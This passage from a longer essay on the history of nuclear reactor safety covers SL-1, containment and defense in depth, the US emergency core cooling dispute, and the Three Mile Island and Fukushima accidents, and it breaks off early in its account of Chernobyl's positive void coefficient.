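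However, three people died at SL-1. The site's isolation kept the accident from harming the public, but it did not protect the men standing on the reactor. The AEC's briefing film on the accident reports a release of about 80 curies of radioactive iodine, which it treats as insignificant because the site was so remote. That is a fair judgment about the risk to the neighbors, but it does not account for the risk to the crew.

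BORAX-I had tested the sudden removal of a control rod six years before the SL-1 accident, at the same site and by the laboratory that went on to design SL-1. The three deaths at SL-1, which was not running such a test, were therefore also not necessary to learn of the danger. The people at BORAX-I watched from half a mile away, while SL-1's design let a man pull the rod out by hand. SL-1's operators had measured the rod that could cause the accident less than four months before it happened. Testing had already provided most of the warning, but nobody had turned it into a rule.

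## Defense in depth and the dispute over emergency core cooling

Distance protected the public from the Idaho reactors, but a utility needs its power plants near its customers. In 1950 the AEC's safety advisers linked distance to size with a simple rule. Nobody was to live within R miles of a reactor, where

R = 0.01 × √P

and P is the power in kilowatts. For the 250-megawatt B Reactor at Hanford, R is 5 miles. For a plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, a common size by the 1970s, R is 0.01 × √3,000,000, or about 17 miles. That circle covers some 940 square miles, nearly the land area of Rhode Island. The area grows in direct proportion to the power, so a utility could not save land by building one large plant instead of several small ones.

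In the early 1950s General Electric avoided such an exclusion zone at West Milton, New York, by putting a prototype submarine reactor inside a steel sphere 225 feet across. A containment building is nearly airtight. If it leaks 0.1% of its contents a day, a typical design figure, only about one part in 12,000 escapes in the first two hours, which gives people nearby time to leave. Containment was also cheaper than land. Utilities had to buy the exclusion zone, so they pressed manufacturers to build in more safeguards, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*.

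The files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC as regulator in 1975, show how cautiously the AEC accepted safety equipment in place of distance from populated areas. In an early document, the AEC held that there was too little data to set specific site criteria. A later proposal based the distances on a "maximum credible accident". In the final siting rule of 1962, which the NRC inherited, the AEC expected experience with licensed plants to show how far safeguards could replace isolation.

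### Five levels and a single failure

Containment became one layer among several, an approach that engineers call defense in depth. The international version comes from INSAG, a group of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. INSAG first described five levels in 1988, according to Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*, and devoted a whole IAEA report to them in 1996:

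| Level | Purpose | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, good construction |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control systems, automatic shutdown, inspection |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Emergency cooling and other safety systems |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra equipment, measures to protect containment |
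| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release | Emergency response outside the plant |

INSAG wanted the fifth level even where the first four looked sufficient. It wrote that dismissing off-site emergency plans would be inconsistent with defense in depth, in a passage that appears in Greenpeace's *India's Nuclear Disaster Plans, Out-Dated and Inadequate* (2016).

For the third level, regulators specify the accidents a plant must be able to withstand, called design-basis accidents. For water-cooled reactors, the most demanding was a sudden, complete break in the largest coolant pipe, with water pouring out of both ends. Designers must also meet the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails, so where one pump would be enough, the plant needs at least two.

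As with the double contingency principle, much of the protection depends on the barriers failing independently. Suppose a plant has two barriers, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in 10,000 demands. But suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a maintenance error repeated on each. That cause alone defeats both barriers once in 1,000 demands. The remaining failures coincide about once in 12,000, so both barriers fail together slightly more often than once in 1,000 demands.

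Adding a third barrier of the same kind hardly helps if the shared cause would disable it too. The risk that all three fail together stays at about one in 1,000, whereas it would be one in a million if they were independent. A barrier that works differently, like the cadmium solution that backed up Fermi's rods, helps much more.

### How containment came to depend on cooling

When a large coolant pipe breaks, much of the water turns to steam and escapes. The control rods stop the chain reaction, but decay heat can still melt the core. An emergency core cooling system is supposed to prevent this by quickly pumping in more water.

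Until the mid-1960s, reactor experts thought the containment building would hold even if emergency cooling failed. But by then utilities were ordering much larger plants. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, notes that designs reached 1,000 megawatts of electricity when operating experience went no higher than about 200. Larger cores produce more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. In 1966 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, began asking what a melted core would do to the building. The core might melt through the concrete floor or set off a steam or hydrogen explosion.

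The two barriers were therefore not independent, because a cooling failure could cause containment to fail. If cooling fails once in 100 demands and the molten core then breaches containment half the time, the public is exposed once in 200 demands, rather than the once in 10,000 expected if each barrier failed independently once in 100 demands.

The committee drafted a letter calling for better emergency cooling and for designs that could survive a meltdown without it. According to Walker's fuller official history for the NRC, the AEC's commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back because they feared the public would misunderstand it. They instead appointed a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge. The task force reported in October 1967 that nobody could be certain containment would survive a meltdown, but that existing emergency cooling was reliable enough to prevent one.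 Ergen and a minority of the members thought many of the conclusions were judgments rather than facts. The AEC's regulatory staff told the safeguards committee that the test data were inadequate.

Better data were supposed to come from LOFT, the Loss-of-Fluid Test, a 50-megawatt reactor under construction in Idaho. The original plan was to let its core melt, but in 1967 the AEC decided to use it to test emergency cooling. The redesign, weak management, stricter quality standards and tight budgets all delayed the project. The AEC was also moving safety money to fast breeder reactors, and its budget overseers asked why it needed more research on plants it was already licensing as safe.

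### The Idaho tests of 1970

While LOFT was under construction, the Idaho researchers worked with a much smaller model. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. In November and December 1970 they ran four tests in which they let the hot water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

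In February 1971 the researchers reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant". That month the AEC adopted a design criterion requiring every plant to have "abundant emergency core cooling", according to a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975).

The model had only one coolant loop, while a real plant has two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. The tests therefore did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant. But the researchers had not expected the result, and this cast doubt on the calculations that predicted emergency cooling would work in real plants. One of the researchers said they were fairly sure they could flood a real core but could not put a number on the margin.

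The AEC was badly placed to find out. It had already dismantled the model to build a better one, and eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT were about to lose their jobs. It also tried to keep the results secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, until the *Washington Post* reported them on its front page in May 1971.

In June the AEC issued interim limits. After a pipe break, the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, had to stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C). Manufacturers also had to assume that emergency water would bypass the core until the first rush of steam was over, a loss of a quarter to a third of the supply. The AEC could not say how much water a real plant would lose, so it required every plant to manage without that share. Some plants could comply only by reducing power, by an estimated 7 or 8% at two reactors in Florida. Walker thinks the AEC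 acted this quickly mainly for political reasons, since it could otherwise have waited for more tests.

### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The dispute continued after the AEC set interim limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, said emergency cooling was likely to fail and called for a halt to new operating licenses. In December 1971 a licensing board declined to license the Indian Point II plant near New York because the board did not have enough information. The AEC then held hearings on emergency cooling covering all plants. They lasted 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages.

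The AEC limited the hearings to whether its criteria would ensure cooling after a pipe broke, and did not allow discussion of what might cause a break or how likely one was. Within that limit, the record was unusually open. Two AEC staff members who largely disagreed with the agency's original position gave their views, as did researchers from Oak Ridge and Idaho. A coalition of critics called the Consolidated National Intervenors questioned witnesses for more than 50 days.

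The staff set out its reasoning in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). It admitted that knowledge of the physics was incomplete and that no program could predict the accident accurately. But it argued that an accurate prediction was "not needed for safety evaluation". A calculation only had to give a worse result than the real accident would. The staff aimed to ensure this by fixing unfavorable assumptions in advance:

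| Uncertain item | Assumption in the calculation | What the staff expected |
|---|---|---|
| Decay heat | 1.2 times the standard value | Less |
| Water injected while steam is rushing out of the break | All lost | Some stays in the system |
| Coolant pumps while the core refills | Locked, so that they obstruct the flow | Speed poorly known, but some pumps probably still turning |
| Electricity | No outside supply, plus the worst single failure on site | More equipment running, and sooner |
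| Fuel | Even the hottest rod must stay within the limits | Most rods much cooler |

At the 6% of full power given earlier, decay heat in a 3,000-megawatt plant is 180 megawatts just after shutdown. The first assumption means preparing for 216. As for the last assumption, a manufacturer had calculated that when the hottest rod reached about 2,200°F, almost 80% of the rods would never exceed 1,900°F.

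The intervenors asked whether varying the inputs within their range of uncertainty could make an acceptable result unacceptable. The staff replied that the question made no sense for a calculation that was already pessimistic, because measuring uncertainty requires starting from a realistic calculation and seeing how far the truth might lie on either side. That is correct, but it meant that the staff could not say how large the total margin was. It believed the margin was ample because each assumption was pessimistic, which is weaker evidence than a measurement, and the Idaho tests had just shown that the calculations could omit an entire effect.

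### A limit of 2,200°F

The AEC issued its final rule at the end of 1973 and published it in the Federal Register in January 1974. The rule kept the fixed assumptions, lowered the limit on cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C), and added a limit on oxidation.

Cladding is mostly zirconium, which takes up oxygen from hot steam and becomes brittle. When the emergency water arrives, the sudden cooling can shatter the cladding, and broken fuel may block the water. Manufacturers had said cladding would survive up to 2,700°F. But researchers at Oak Ridge had found significant embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500°F and after 35 minutes at 1,950°F, so a temperature limit alone was not enough.

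*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces the oxidation limit to tests at Oak Ridge. A researcher named Hobson oxidized pieces of cladding in steam, dropped them into water, cut them into rings and crushed the rings. At 135°C, about the temperature of the water refilling a core, the rings lost all ability to bend once brittle layers made up about 44% of the original wall. The AEC turned this result into a limit that was easier to calculate, allowing no more than 17% of the wall to react with steam.

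Other researchers had simply heated tubes and cooled them suddenly in water, and many survived harsher treatment than the limits allowed. The commissioners found this reassuring but would not base the rule on it, because that would have required "an assumption of knowledge of the detailed process", and they did not think anyone had that knowledge. They wanted cladding that could still bend, because it would be more likely to survive forces that nobody had calculated.

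Later tests largely supported the commissioners' caution. Tubes that were free to shrink as they cooled had a large margin, as the commissioners had expected. In the early 1980s Uetsuka and colleagues in Japan tested tubes held at both ends during cooling, as neighboring parts might hold them in a real core, and found that the 17% limit still appeared adequate but most of the extra margin was gone. Part of what looked like excessive caution in 1973 had therefore covered the effect of this restraint, which nobody had yet tested. In a French test on a bundle of rods, one rod broke up with about 16% of its wall oxidized, but it had reached about 1,330°C, well above the temperature limit.

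The AEC also kept a more general requirement that the core remain in a shape that water can cool. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* describes the two numerical limits as substitutes for this requirement, and the requirement itself as a safeguard against unforeseen kinds of failure.

### LOFT and the change of 1988

Congress split the AEC in 1974, partly because critics objected to one agency both promoting and regulating nuclear power. After the hearings, the regulators' research focused on measuring the margins that licensing had assumed, according to an NRC review of the program.

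LOFT ran its first test with a nuclear core in December 1978, seven years later than planned. The operators opened a simulated break in a coolant pipe and let the emergency system respond. The cladding peaked at about 520°C, less than half the limit of 1,204°C and lower than the models had predicted. Water had rewetted the fuel while coolant was still escaping, which the models had not predicted. In a 1982 test, the operators slowed the pumps quickly. The early rewetting did not occur, and the cladding reached about 800°C.

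These results suggested that the fixed assumptions were very pessimistic, but also that relying on the first good result would have been wrong, because that result depended on the pumps. LOFT had a sixtieth of the power of a 3,000-megawatt plant, so engineers still needed models to apply its results. No power plant has ever had a complete break of its largest coolant pipe, so such experiments are the closest thing to a direct test.

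In 1988 the NRC changed the rule to let plants either keep using the fixed assumptions or calculate the accident realistically, provided they stated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. In its guidance, the NRC treats 95% as high enough. For example, the fixed assumptions might give a peak temperature of 2,150°F, while a realistic calculation gives 1,500°F with a 95% chance of staying below 1,850°F. With a limit of 2,200°F, the first result leaves a margin of 50 degrees and the second leaves 350, so the plant might be able to run at higher power.

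One way to find such a figure is to run the program 59 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges. The chance that all 59 results fall within the lowest 95% of possible outcomes is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The highest result is therefore at least as bad as 95% of possible outcomes, with 95% confidence. This largely answers the question the intervenors asked in 1973, but only for uncertainties that the program includes. An effect missing from the program will be missing from all 59 runs.

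The limits of 2,200°F and 17% stayed in place, though Chung and Garde (1979) had found both conservative and thought that researchers could replace them with a more exact criterion based on how oxidized cladding behaves. But later research found new ways for cladding to become brittle. In response, the NRC proposed a rule in 2014, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, that would have made plants account for the hydrogen cladding absorbs. Hache and Chung explain that fuel used for longer can pick up more hydrogen. The 17% limit was based on rings of unused cladding, so it had less margin for old fuel than for new.

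This is one of the best cases for the engineering position in the nuclear record. Regulators used margin where they lacked knowledge, paid for experiments, and relaxed the method of calculation when the results allowed it. The order of events supports the understanding-first position, since utilities built dozens of large plants before anyone had tested emergency cooling on a nuclear core. The margin proved sufficient in the tests, but nobody could have demonstrated that when regulators licensed the plants.

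### Faults that layers can hide

Layers can also hide faults, and the arithmetic leaves this out. When one layer fails and another makes up for it, nothing visible happens, so the fault can remain for months. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen called this the fallacy of defense in depth. Nobody notices a fault in a standby pump, for example, until they need the pump.

Frequent testing reduces this problem. Suppose a standby pump develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. If the operators test it once a year, each fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the pump is out of order 5% of the time. With monthly tests the figure is 0.4%. But tests can find only the faults they are designed to reveal, and maintenance can introduce new ones.

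An added safeguard can also cause an accident. The Enrico Fermi plant in Michigan was a breeder reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Its builders had installed pieces of zirconium to spread out molten fuel if the core melted. In October 1966 two of these pieces broke loose and blocked the flow of sodium, and two of the plant's 103 fuel assemblies partly melted. Finding the cause took months, and the zirconium pieces did not appear on the construction drawings.

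The third danger is overconfidence. When the safeguards committee asked in 1965 whether the steel vessel around a reactor core could burst, a spokesman for one manufacturer said the possibility of a massive failure had been "reduced to zero". A year later General Electric suggested that better emergency cooling might justify "compensating adjustments" in the equipment that limits the effects of an accident. Clifford Beck of the regulatory staff refused, arguing that plants needed both until the chance of a major accident was negligible. The AEC had put off research on emergency cooling because it was confident its plants were safe.

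Defenders answer that these are reasons to apply the concept better. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, engineers at the French utility EDF, argue in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (2017) that even the Fukushima accident confirmed its merits. In its 2024 IAEA report, INSAG includes organizational and behavioral failures, as well as equipment failures, among those the levels must guard against. The defenders are right that removing a layer would not have prevented most of the failures described here, with the Fermi plant as the clear exception. But if every accident is a reason for more layers, no accident could count against the concept. A better test is whether a particular layer still works when the others have failed, and in 1966 containment did not clearly pass it.

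### US rules in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reduce bureaucracy and speed up the use of nuclear energy. The NRC has since been rewriting most of its regulations. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, marks some of the resulting rules as completed and gives expected dates for others.

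The most important one for defense in depth is Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that the NRC finalized in March 2026. Congress had asked for it in 2019, well before the order. The older rules assume a water-cooled reactor, so other designs needed exemptions, while Part 53 can apply to any type, according to an NRC announcement. Under Part 53, designers can use risk analyses to determine their safety requirements (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). It is voluntary, so companies can still use the older rules (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

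Part 53 keeps defense in depth as a legal requirement. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports that applicants must demonstrate it for the beyond-design-basis accidents they analyze, including combinations of equipment failures, human errors and outside hazards. For design-basis accidents, the dose limit is 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the plant's exclusion area, the same figure the 1962 siting rule used. Distance from the reactor therefore still matters, but a designer can now reduce the distance needed by showing that less radiation would escape.

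Part 53 continues the move toward realistic calculation that the NRC began in 1988. By then the NRC had years of experiments on water-cooled reactors and experience from many operating plants. Designers of new reactor types have much less of both, and a risk analysis is only as accurate as the failure rates it uses, including the rates of failures that share a cause. For these reactors, defense in depth again has to cover much that nobody has measured.

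## Three Mile Island and Fukushima: layers of protection outside their assumptions

The AEC's hearings and the LOFT tests dealt mainly with a sudden break in a plant's largest pipe. On 28 March 1979, less than four months after LOFT's first nuclear test, Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a small valve, and about half of its core melted.

### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

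Three Mile Island Unit 2 had a pressurized-water reactor. Pumps sent water through the core at about 2,155 pounds per square inch, a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. The hot water passed through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with steam in its upper part, controlled the pressure of the reactor's water. If the pressure rose too high, a relief valve on top of the tank opened.

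Just after four in the morning, the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into an air system that operated some valves. The reactor's water heated up, the relief valve opened, and the reactor scrammed after eight seconds. The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open.

Emergency cooling started automatically after two minutes and pumped in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators thought the system was getting too full, so about two and a half minutes later they turned off one of the two pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. They also began draining water through another pipe. Over the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of the reactor's water. That is an average of 320 gallons a minute, about a third of what the emergency pumps could supply.

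Shortly after five, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared damage and had turned off all four by 5:41. The water fell below the top of the core, and the exposed zirconium cladding reacted with steam to produce hydrogen. At 6:22 somebody closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. For reasons nobody has explained, almost another hour passed before the operators turned the emergency pumps back up, and then they ran them for only 18 minutes. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been uncovered.

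For years nobody knew how bad the damage was. A 1979 estimate put the liquefied fuel at between zero and a few tons. Workers began removing the fuel in October 1985, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. They found that about half the core had melted and that roughly 20 tons of it had run to the bottom of the steel vessel, which held.

### A rising level in an emptying reactor

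The operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in the pressurizer. The vessel around the core had no gauge because, as the NRC explains, it was always full in normal operation. The pressurizer level shows how much water the reactor holds only while all the steam is in the pressurizer. At 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 645°F. With the relief valve open, the pressure fell to around 1,300 pounds per square inch, where water boils at about 580°F, roughly the temperature of the water in the reactor. Steam formed around the fuel and pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose as the reactor emptied.

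The operators' training made this worse by teaching them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. The panel showed pressure and temperature separately, with no warning that the two readings together meant boiling. The relief valve's indicator light showed only that the electric signal holding the valve open had ended, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

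The operators had other clues. The pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and under a written procedure, 200°F indicated an open valve. But a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, so they were used to readings near 200. Water was collecting on the containment floor, and neutron counts had risen, a sign that steam was displacing water in the core. The operators had to notice these clues amid more than 100 alarms in the first minutes, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. Accounts differ on why the crew closed the backup valve. In one, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, and in another, the crew could think of nothing else to try.

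Several investigations blamed operator error. A commission appointed by President Carter agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps on. But it placed more of the blame on their training, confusing procedures, the design of the control room, and a regulator that focused far more on equipment than on people. The commission's judgment is fairer, because the crew responded to a high pressurizer level as they had been trained to.

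### Warnings about small leaks

The danger of small leaks was in print four years earlier. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how often chains of failures would melt a core. For pressurized-water reactors, it gave these rates:

| Width of the opening | Leaks per reactor | Resulting core melts per reactor |
|---|---|---|
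| More than 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in about 330,000 years |
| 2 to 6 inches | 1 in about 3,300 years | 1 in about 170,000 years |
| ½ to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 50,000 years |

In each row, 2 or 3% of leaks end in a melted core. Small leaks contributed most to the risk because they were the most common, and the emergency pumps that dealt with them were not much more reliable than those for large breaks.

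The study had little influence at first. The AEC had commissioned it partly to reassure the public, and its summary presented very low risks with more confidence than the data allowed. NRC historian Thomas Wellock recounts in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that outside reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The NRC disowned the summary about two months before the accident, and regulators gradually returned to the method afterwards.

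The study identified the right weak point, but its figures made a core melt look unlikely. American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years by 1979. At the rates in the table, the expected number of small leaks over that time was 0.4, and the expected number of core melts caused by them was 0.008, or about a 1 in 125 chance of one. One accident cannot show whether the figures were too low or the industry was unlucky. But the study's examples of human error mostly involve operators failing to do something, such as realigning the pumps once the first supply of water ran out. It is harder to estimate how often operators will turn off working pumps for what seems a good reason.

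A similar failure had already occurred in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back emergency cooling. No harm followed, because the reactor was at only 9% power and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that at full power the core might well have been uncovered, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility, raised similar concerns. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed these warnings on to the plants before March 1979.

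Engineers focused on large breaks because they thought a plant able to survive the worst break could survive a smaller one. That is true of the pumps. But a large break is over so quickly that automatic systems must handle it alone, while a small leak gives operators hours to intervene, correctly or not.

### What the containment kept in

On the afternoon of the accident, hydrogen burned in the containment building and raised the pressure by 28 pounds per square inch. The licensing review had assumed that hydrogen would take weeks to become significant, even after a large break. The building held and protected the public because its designers had made it strong enough for about 60 pounds per square inch, to withstand the steam from a large broken pipe. The same attention to large breaks had left the operators unprepared.

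Pipes still carried radioactive water and gas past the barrier into an auxiliary building next door, and most of the radioactivity that escaped took this route. The plant released between 2.4 and 13 million curies of noble gases, mostly xenon, which is chemically inert and passes through filters. It released only 13 to 17 curies of iodine, which is much more dangerous because the thyroid gland absorbs it. About 22 million curies of iodine stayed in the plant, largely dissolved in water, so less than a millionth of the iodine escaped.

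The roughly 2 million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem, according to the NRC, and nobody at the site boundary received more than 100. Natural background radiation there is 100 to 125 millirem a year. One projection for the presidential commission put the expected number of extra cancers at 0.7, which implies a chance of e^−0.7, or about 50%, that there would be none. The same population would have some 325,000 cancer deaths from other causes, so no survey could detect the difference.

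Later studies mostly fit this expectation. The Health Physics Society's *Society News Archive* (2002) reports that a University of Pittsburgh study of 32,100 people living within five miles found no significant difference in overall cancer deaths. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports slightly higher risks of lung cancer and leukemia, and more thyroid cancer than expected in nearby counties, though the link to the accident is uncertain. Researchers who compare many kinds of cancer will find a few small increases by chance.

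*Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry* disputes the consensus, citing hundreds of residents who described reddened skin, hair loss and vomiting, and biological measurements that indicate exposures of nearly 1,000 millisieverts (100 rem), about a thousand times the official maximum. The Pittsburgh study cannot rule out a high dose to a handful of people, but if such doses had been common within five miles, it should have found many more cancer deaths. The best-documented harm was severe but mostly short-lived distress, especially among nearby residents and families with small children.

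### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

The 1975 study dealt with tidal waves in three sentences. Coastal plants had to be able to withstand the largest expected waves, so the NRC rated the risk as negligible. This reasoning depends on knowing how large a wave to expect.

Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, had six boiling-water reactors, in which the water that cools the core also turns to steam to drive the turbine. Its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), cut a 35-meter bluff down to 10 meters so that the first four reactors would be on firmer ground and closer to the seawater they needed.

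| | Meters above sea level |
|---|---|
| Design wave in the 1966 license, based on a 1960 wave from Chile | 3.1 |
| Design wave after a review in 2002 | 5.7 |
| Design wave after a review in 2009 | 6.1 |
| Ground at Units 1 to 4 | 10 |
| TEPCO's own estimate of 2008 | up to 15.7 |
| Flood at Units 1 to 4 on 11 March 2011 | about 14 to 15 |

The 2008 estimate started from a government finding that a great earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's northeastern coast. TEPCO's engineers took a known earthquake from 1896, assumed it had occurred farther south, off Fukushima, and calculated the resulting tsunami. Managers then asked a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method, and left the defenses unchanged. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-meter figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the actual tsunami.

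People still dispute how clear a warning this was. The government's experts had put the chance of such an earthquake off any one stretch of that coast at about 6% in 30 years, or 1 in 500 a year. That is a hundred times the American study's estimate for core melts caused by small leaks. But the experts also rated their confidence in the figure as low, and Japanese courts acquitted TEPCO's executives of criminal negligence, finding that they could not have foreseen the wave with enough certainty. The 2011 earthquake was also much larger than the one in the calculation, so the close match in wave height was partly luck. None of this justifies doing nothing for three years. Given the low confidence, the true chance might have been 1 in 5,000 a year, but that would still be high for an event that could disable a whole plant.

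### One flood, several layers

When the earthquake struck at 2:46 in the afternoon, Units 1 to 3 were running and shut down automatically, as designed. The shaking cut the outside power lines, and the diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later the tsunami flooded the turbine buildings, where most of the generators and switchgear were in the basements. After the flood, only one of the plant's thirteen generators still supplied power. Two others, air-cooled and in a separate building, stayed dry, but the switchgear that connected them was under water. The flood also disabled the batteries of Units 1 and 2 and wrecked the seawater pumps that carried heat away.

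As an extra measure for severe accidents, TEPCO had arranged for reactors to draw power from neighboring units, but those units had none. Flooding had disabled safety systems and emergency measures at different levels of defense in depth because they all needed electricity, and nearly all of it passed through the same low-lying rooms.

Engineers knew that one cause could disable several safety systems at once, but not how to estimate the probability. The 1975 study assumed that an earthquake had a 1-in-1,000 chance of damaging each of two safety systems. Both would fail in one in a million such earthquakes if the failures were unrelated, and in one in 1,000 if they were completely linked. The NRC had no data to choose between these figures, so it used their geometric mean, about 1 in 33,000. At Fukushima's Units 1 to 4, the failures were almost completely linked.

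The same study had identified the loss of all electric power as an important way a core could melt. It assumed from experience that outside power usually returns within an hour. Japan's design guidelines went further and did not require designers to consider a long blackout, on the assumption that the lines or generators would soon be repaired. Fukushima Daiichi had no outside power for nine days.

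Fission had stopped, but an hour after shutdown Units 2 and 3 were each still producing more than 20 megawatts of decay heat. Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pumps. Steam rose into a tank, condensed and ran back by gravity. The designers had set the system's valves to close if the circuit that detected broken pipes lost power, since that was the safe response to a leak. In a blackout, closing them shut off the cooling. None of the operators on duty had ever used the system, and for hours people at the plant and in Tokyo believed it was working. That evening a gauge showed water above the fuel when the core was probably already uncovered. The gauge compared the reactor's water level with a reference column of water, which had begun to boil away.

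Unit 1's core melted within hours. Unit 3 still had batteries and kept some cooling until 13 March. In Unit 2, a steam-driven pump ran uncontrolled for nearly three days before it failed. Workers had to open valves by hand or with improvised batteries and compressors to relieve the pressure in the containments. Hydrogen leaked out of the containments and blew apart the buildings of Units 1 and 3, and then Unit 4's. Unit 4 had no fuel in its core but shared exhaust pipes with Unit 3.

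The Fukushima plant released roughly a tenth as much radioactivity as Chernobyl did in 1986. About 150,000 people left their homes. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but Fukushima Prefecture attributes more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and the hardships that followed.

### What the Japanese inquiries found

An independent commission of the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made. TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a flood at ground level could cut off all power, and the commission found that the regulators had come to serve the industry's interests. A second inquiry, set up by the government, faulted TEPCO and the regulators for neglecting the risks of tsunamis and severe accidents, and criticized how the staff handled cooling in Units 1 and 3. The IAEA's 2015 report traced these failures to a widespread belief in Japan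 that its plants were too safe for such an accident to be thinkable.

The inquiries disagreed about whether the earthquake damaged safety equipment in Unit 1 before the wave arrived. The parliamentary commission thought it might have, while the government's inquiry and the IAEA found no sign of significant damage. The second view has better support, but high radiation kept inspectors away from the equipment for a long time. If the commission was right, a higher sea wall alone would not have saved Unit 1.

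### Where the missing knowledge lay

Almost none of what went wrong at Three Mile Island and Fukushima concerned reactor physics. At both plants the control rods stopped the chain reaction within seconds, and everyone knew that decay heat would continue. The closest thing to an error in basic science came a few days into the Three Mile Island accident, when NRC officials feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel would explode. They had overlooked that so much hydrogen would keep oxygen from building up.

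At Three Mile Island the gap was in knowledge of the plant. Anyone could have used steam tables to determine that the water was boiling, but few people had worked out how the pressurizer level would change during a leak at the top. Those who had were not in the control room, and their employers had no reliable way of getting the answer to the operators. Engineers also could not confidently predict how molten fuel would affect steel and concrete. The presidential commission thought the containment would probably have survived a complete meltdown, but did not claim to be certain.

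At Fukushima the plant's behavior was better understood. The 1975 study had warned that gas from a melting core would probably burst the smaller containments of boiling-water reactors. The main uncertainty was about tsunamis, and TEPCO and its regulators treated that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

The containment at Three Mile Island is good evidence for the engineering position, because it worked for hours while nobody in the control room understood the fault. But the plant never lost its electricity, which the containment would have needed in a longer accident. The NRC's 1975 study estimated that, at a similar plant with no power to cool the containment, there was about a 60% chance that pressure would burst the building.

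Fukushima lends some support to the understanding-first position, since nobody can set a margin against a wave without some idea of its height. But there were remedies other than better theory. The Onagawa plant, closer to the earthquake, stood nearly 15 meters above the sea because its builders insisted on extra height, and it survived a wave of about 13 meters. At Fukushima Daiichi, the one generator that kept working was air-cooled and stood on slightly higher ground at Unit 6, and it supplied enough power to save Units 5 and 6. TEPCO could have put more generators and their switchgear on the hill behind the plant without predicting how high the next wave would be.

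## Chernobyl: a known instability left uncorrected

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the chain reaction ran out of control, which did not happen at Three Mile Island or Fukushima. The power surge destroyed Unit 4 early on 26 April 1986, seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The button sent rods into the core that probably made the surge worse. Soviet specialists had seen this fault in the rods 28 months earlier.

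### Steam that raised reactivity

Whether boiling raises reactivity in an RBMK, and by how much, depends on what else is in the core. A new RBMK contained about 240 fixed absorbers, and with those in place boiling lowered reactivity. As the fuel burned up, operators removed the absorbers to keep the reactor critical. Water then accounted for more of the remaining absorption, so losing it to boiling raised reactivity.

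*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the IAEA's safety advisers that also reprints two Soviet investigations, gives figures for how steam affected the reactor's reactivity. With fresh fuel, turning all the cooling water to steam lowered reactivity by 2β, where β is the fraction of neutrons that are delayed. In steady operation, it raised reactivity by 4β to 5β. Turning an extra fifth or quarter of the coolant to steam could therefore take the reactor from critical to prompt critical.

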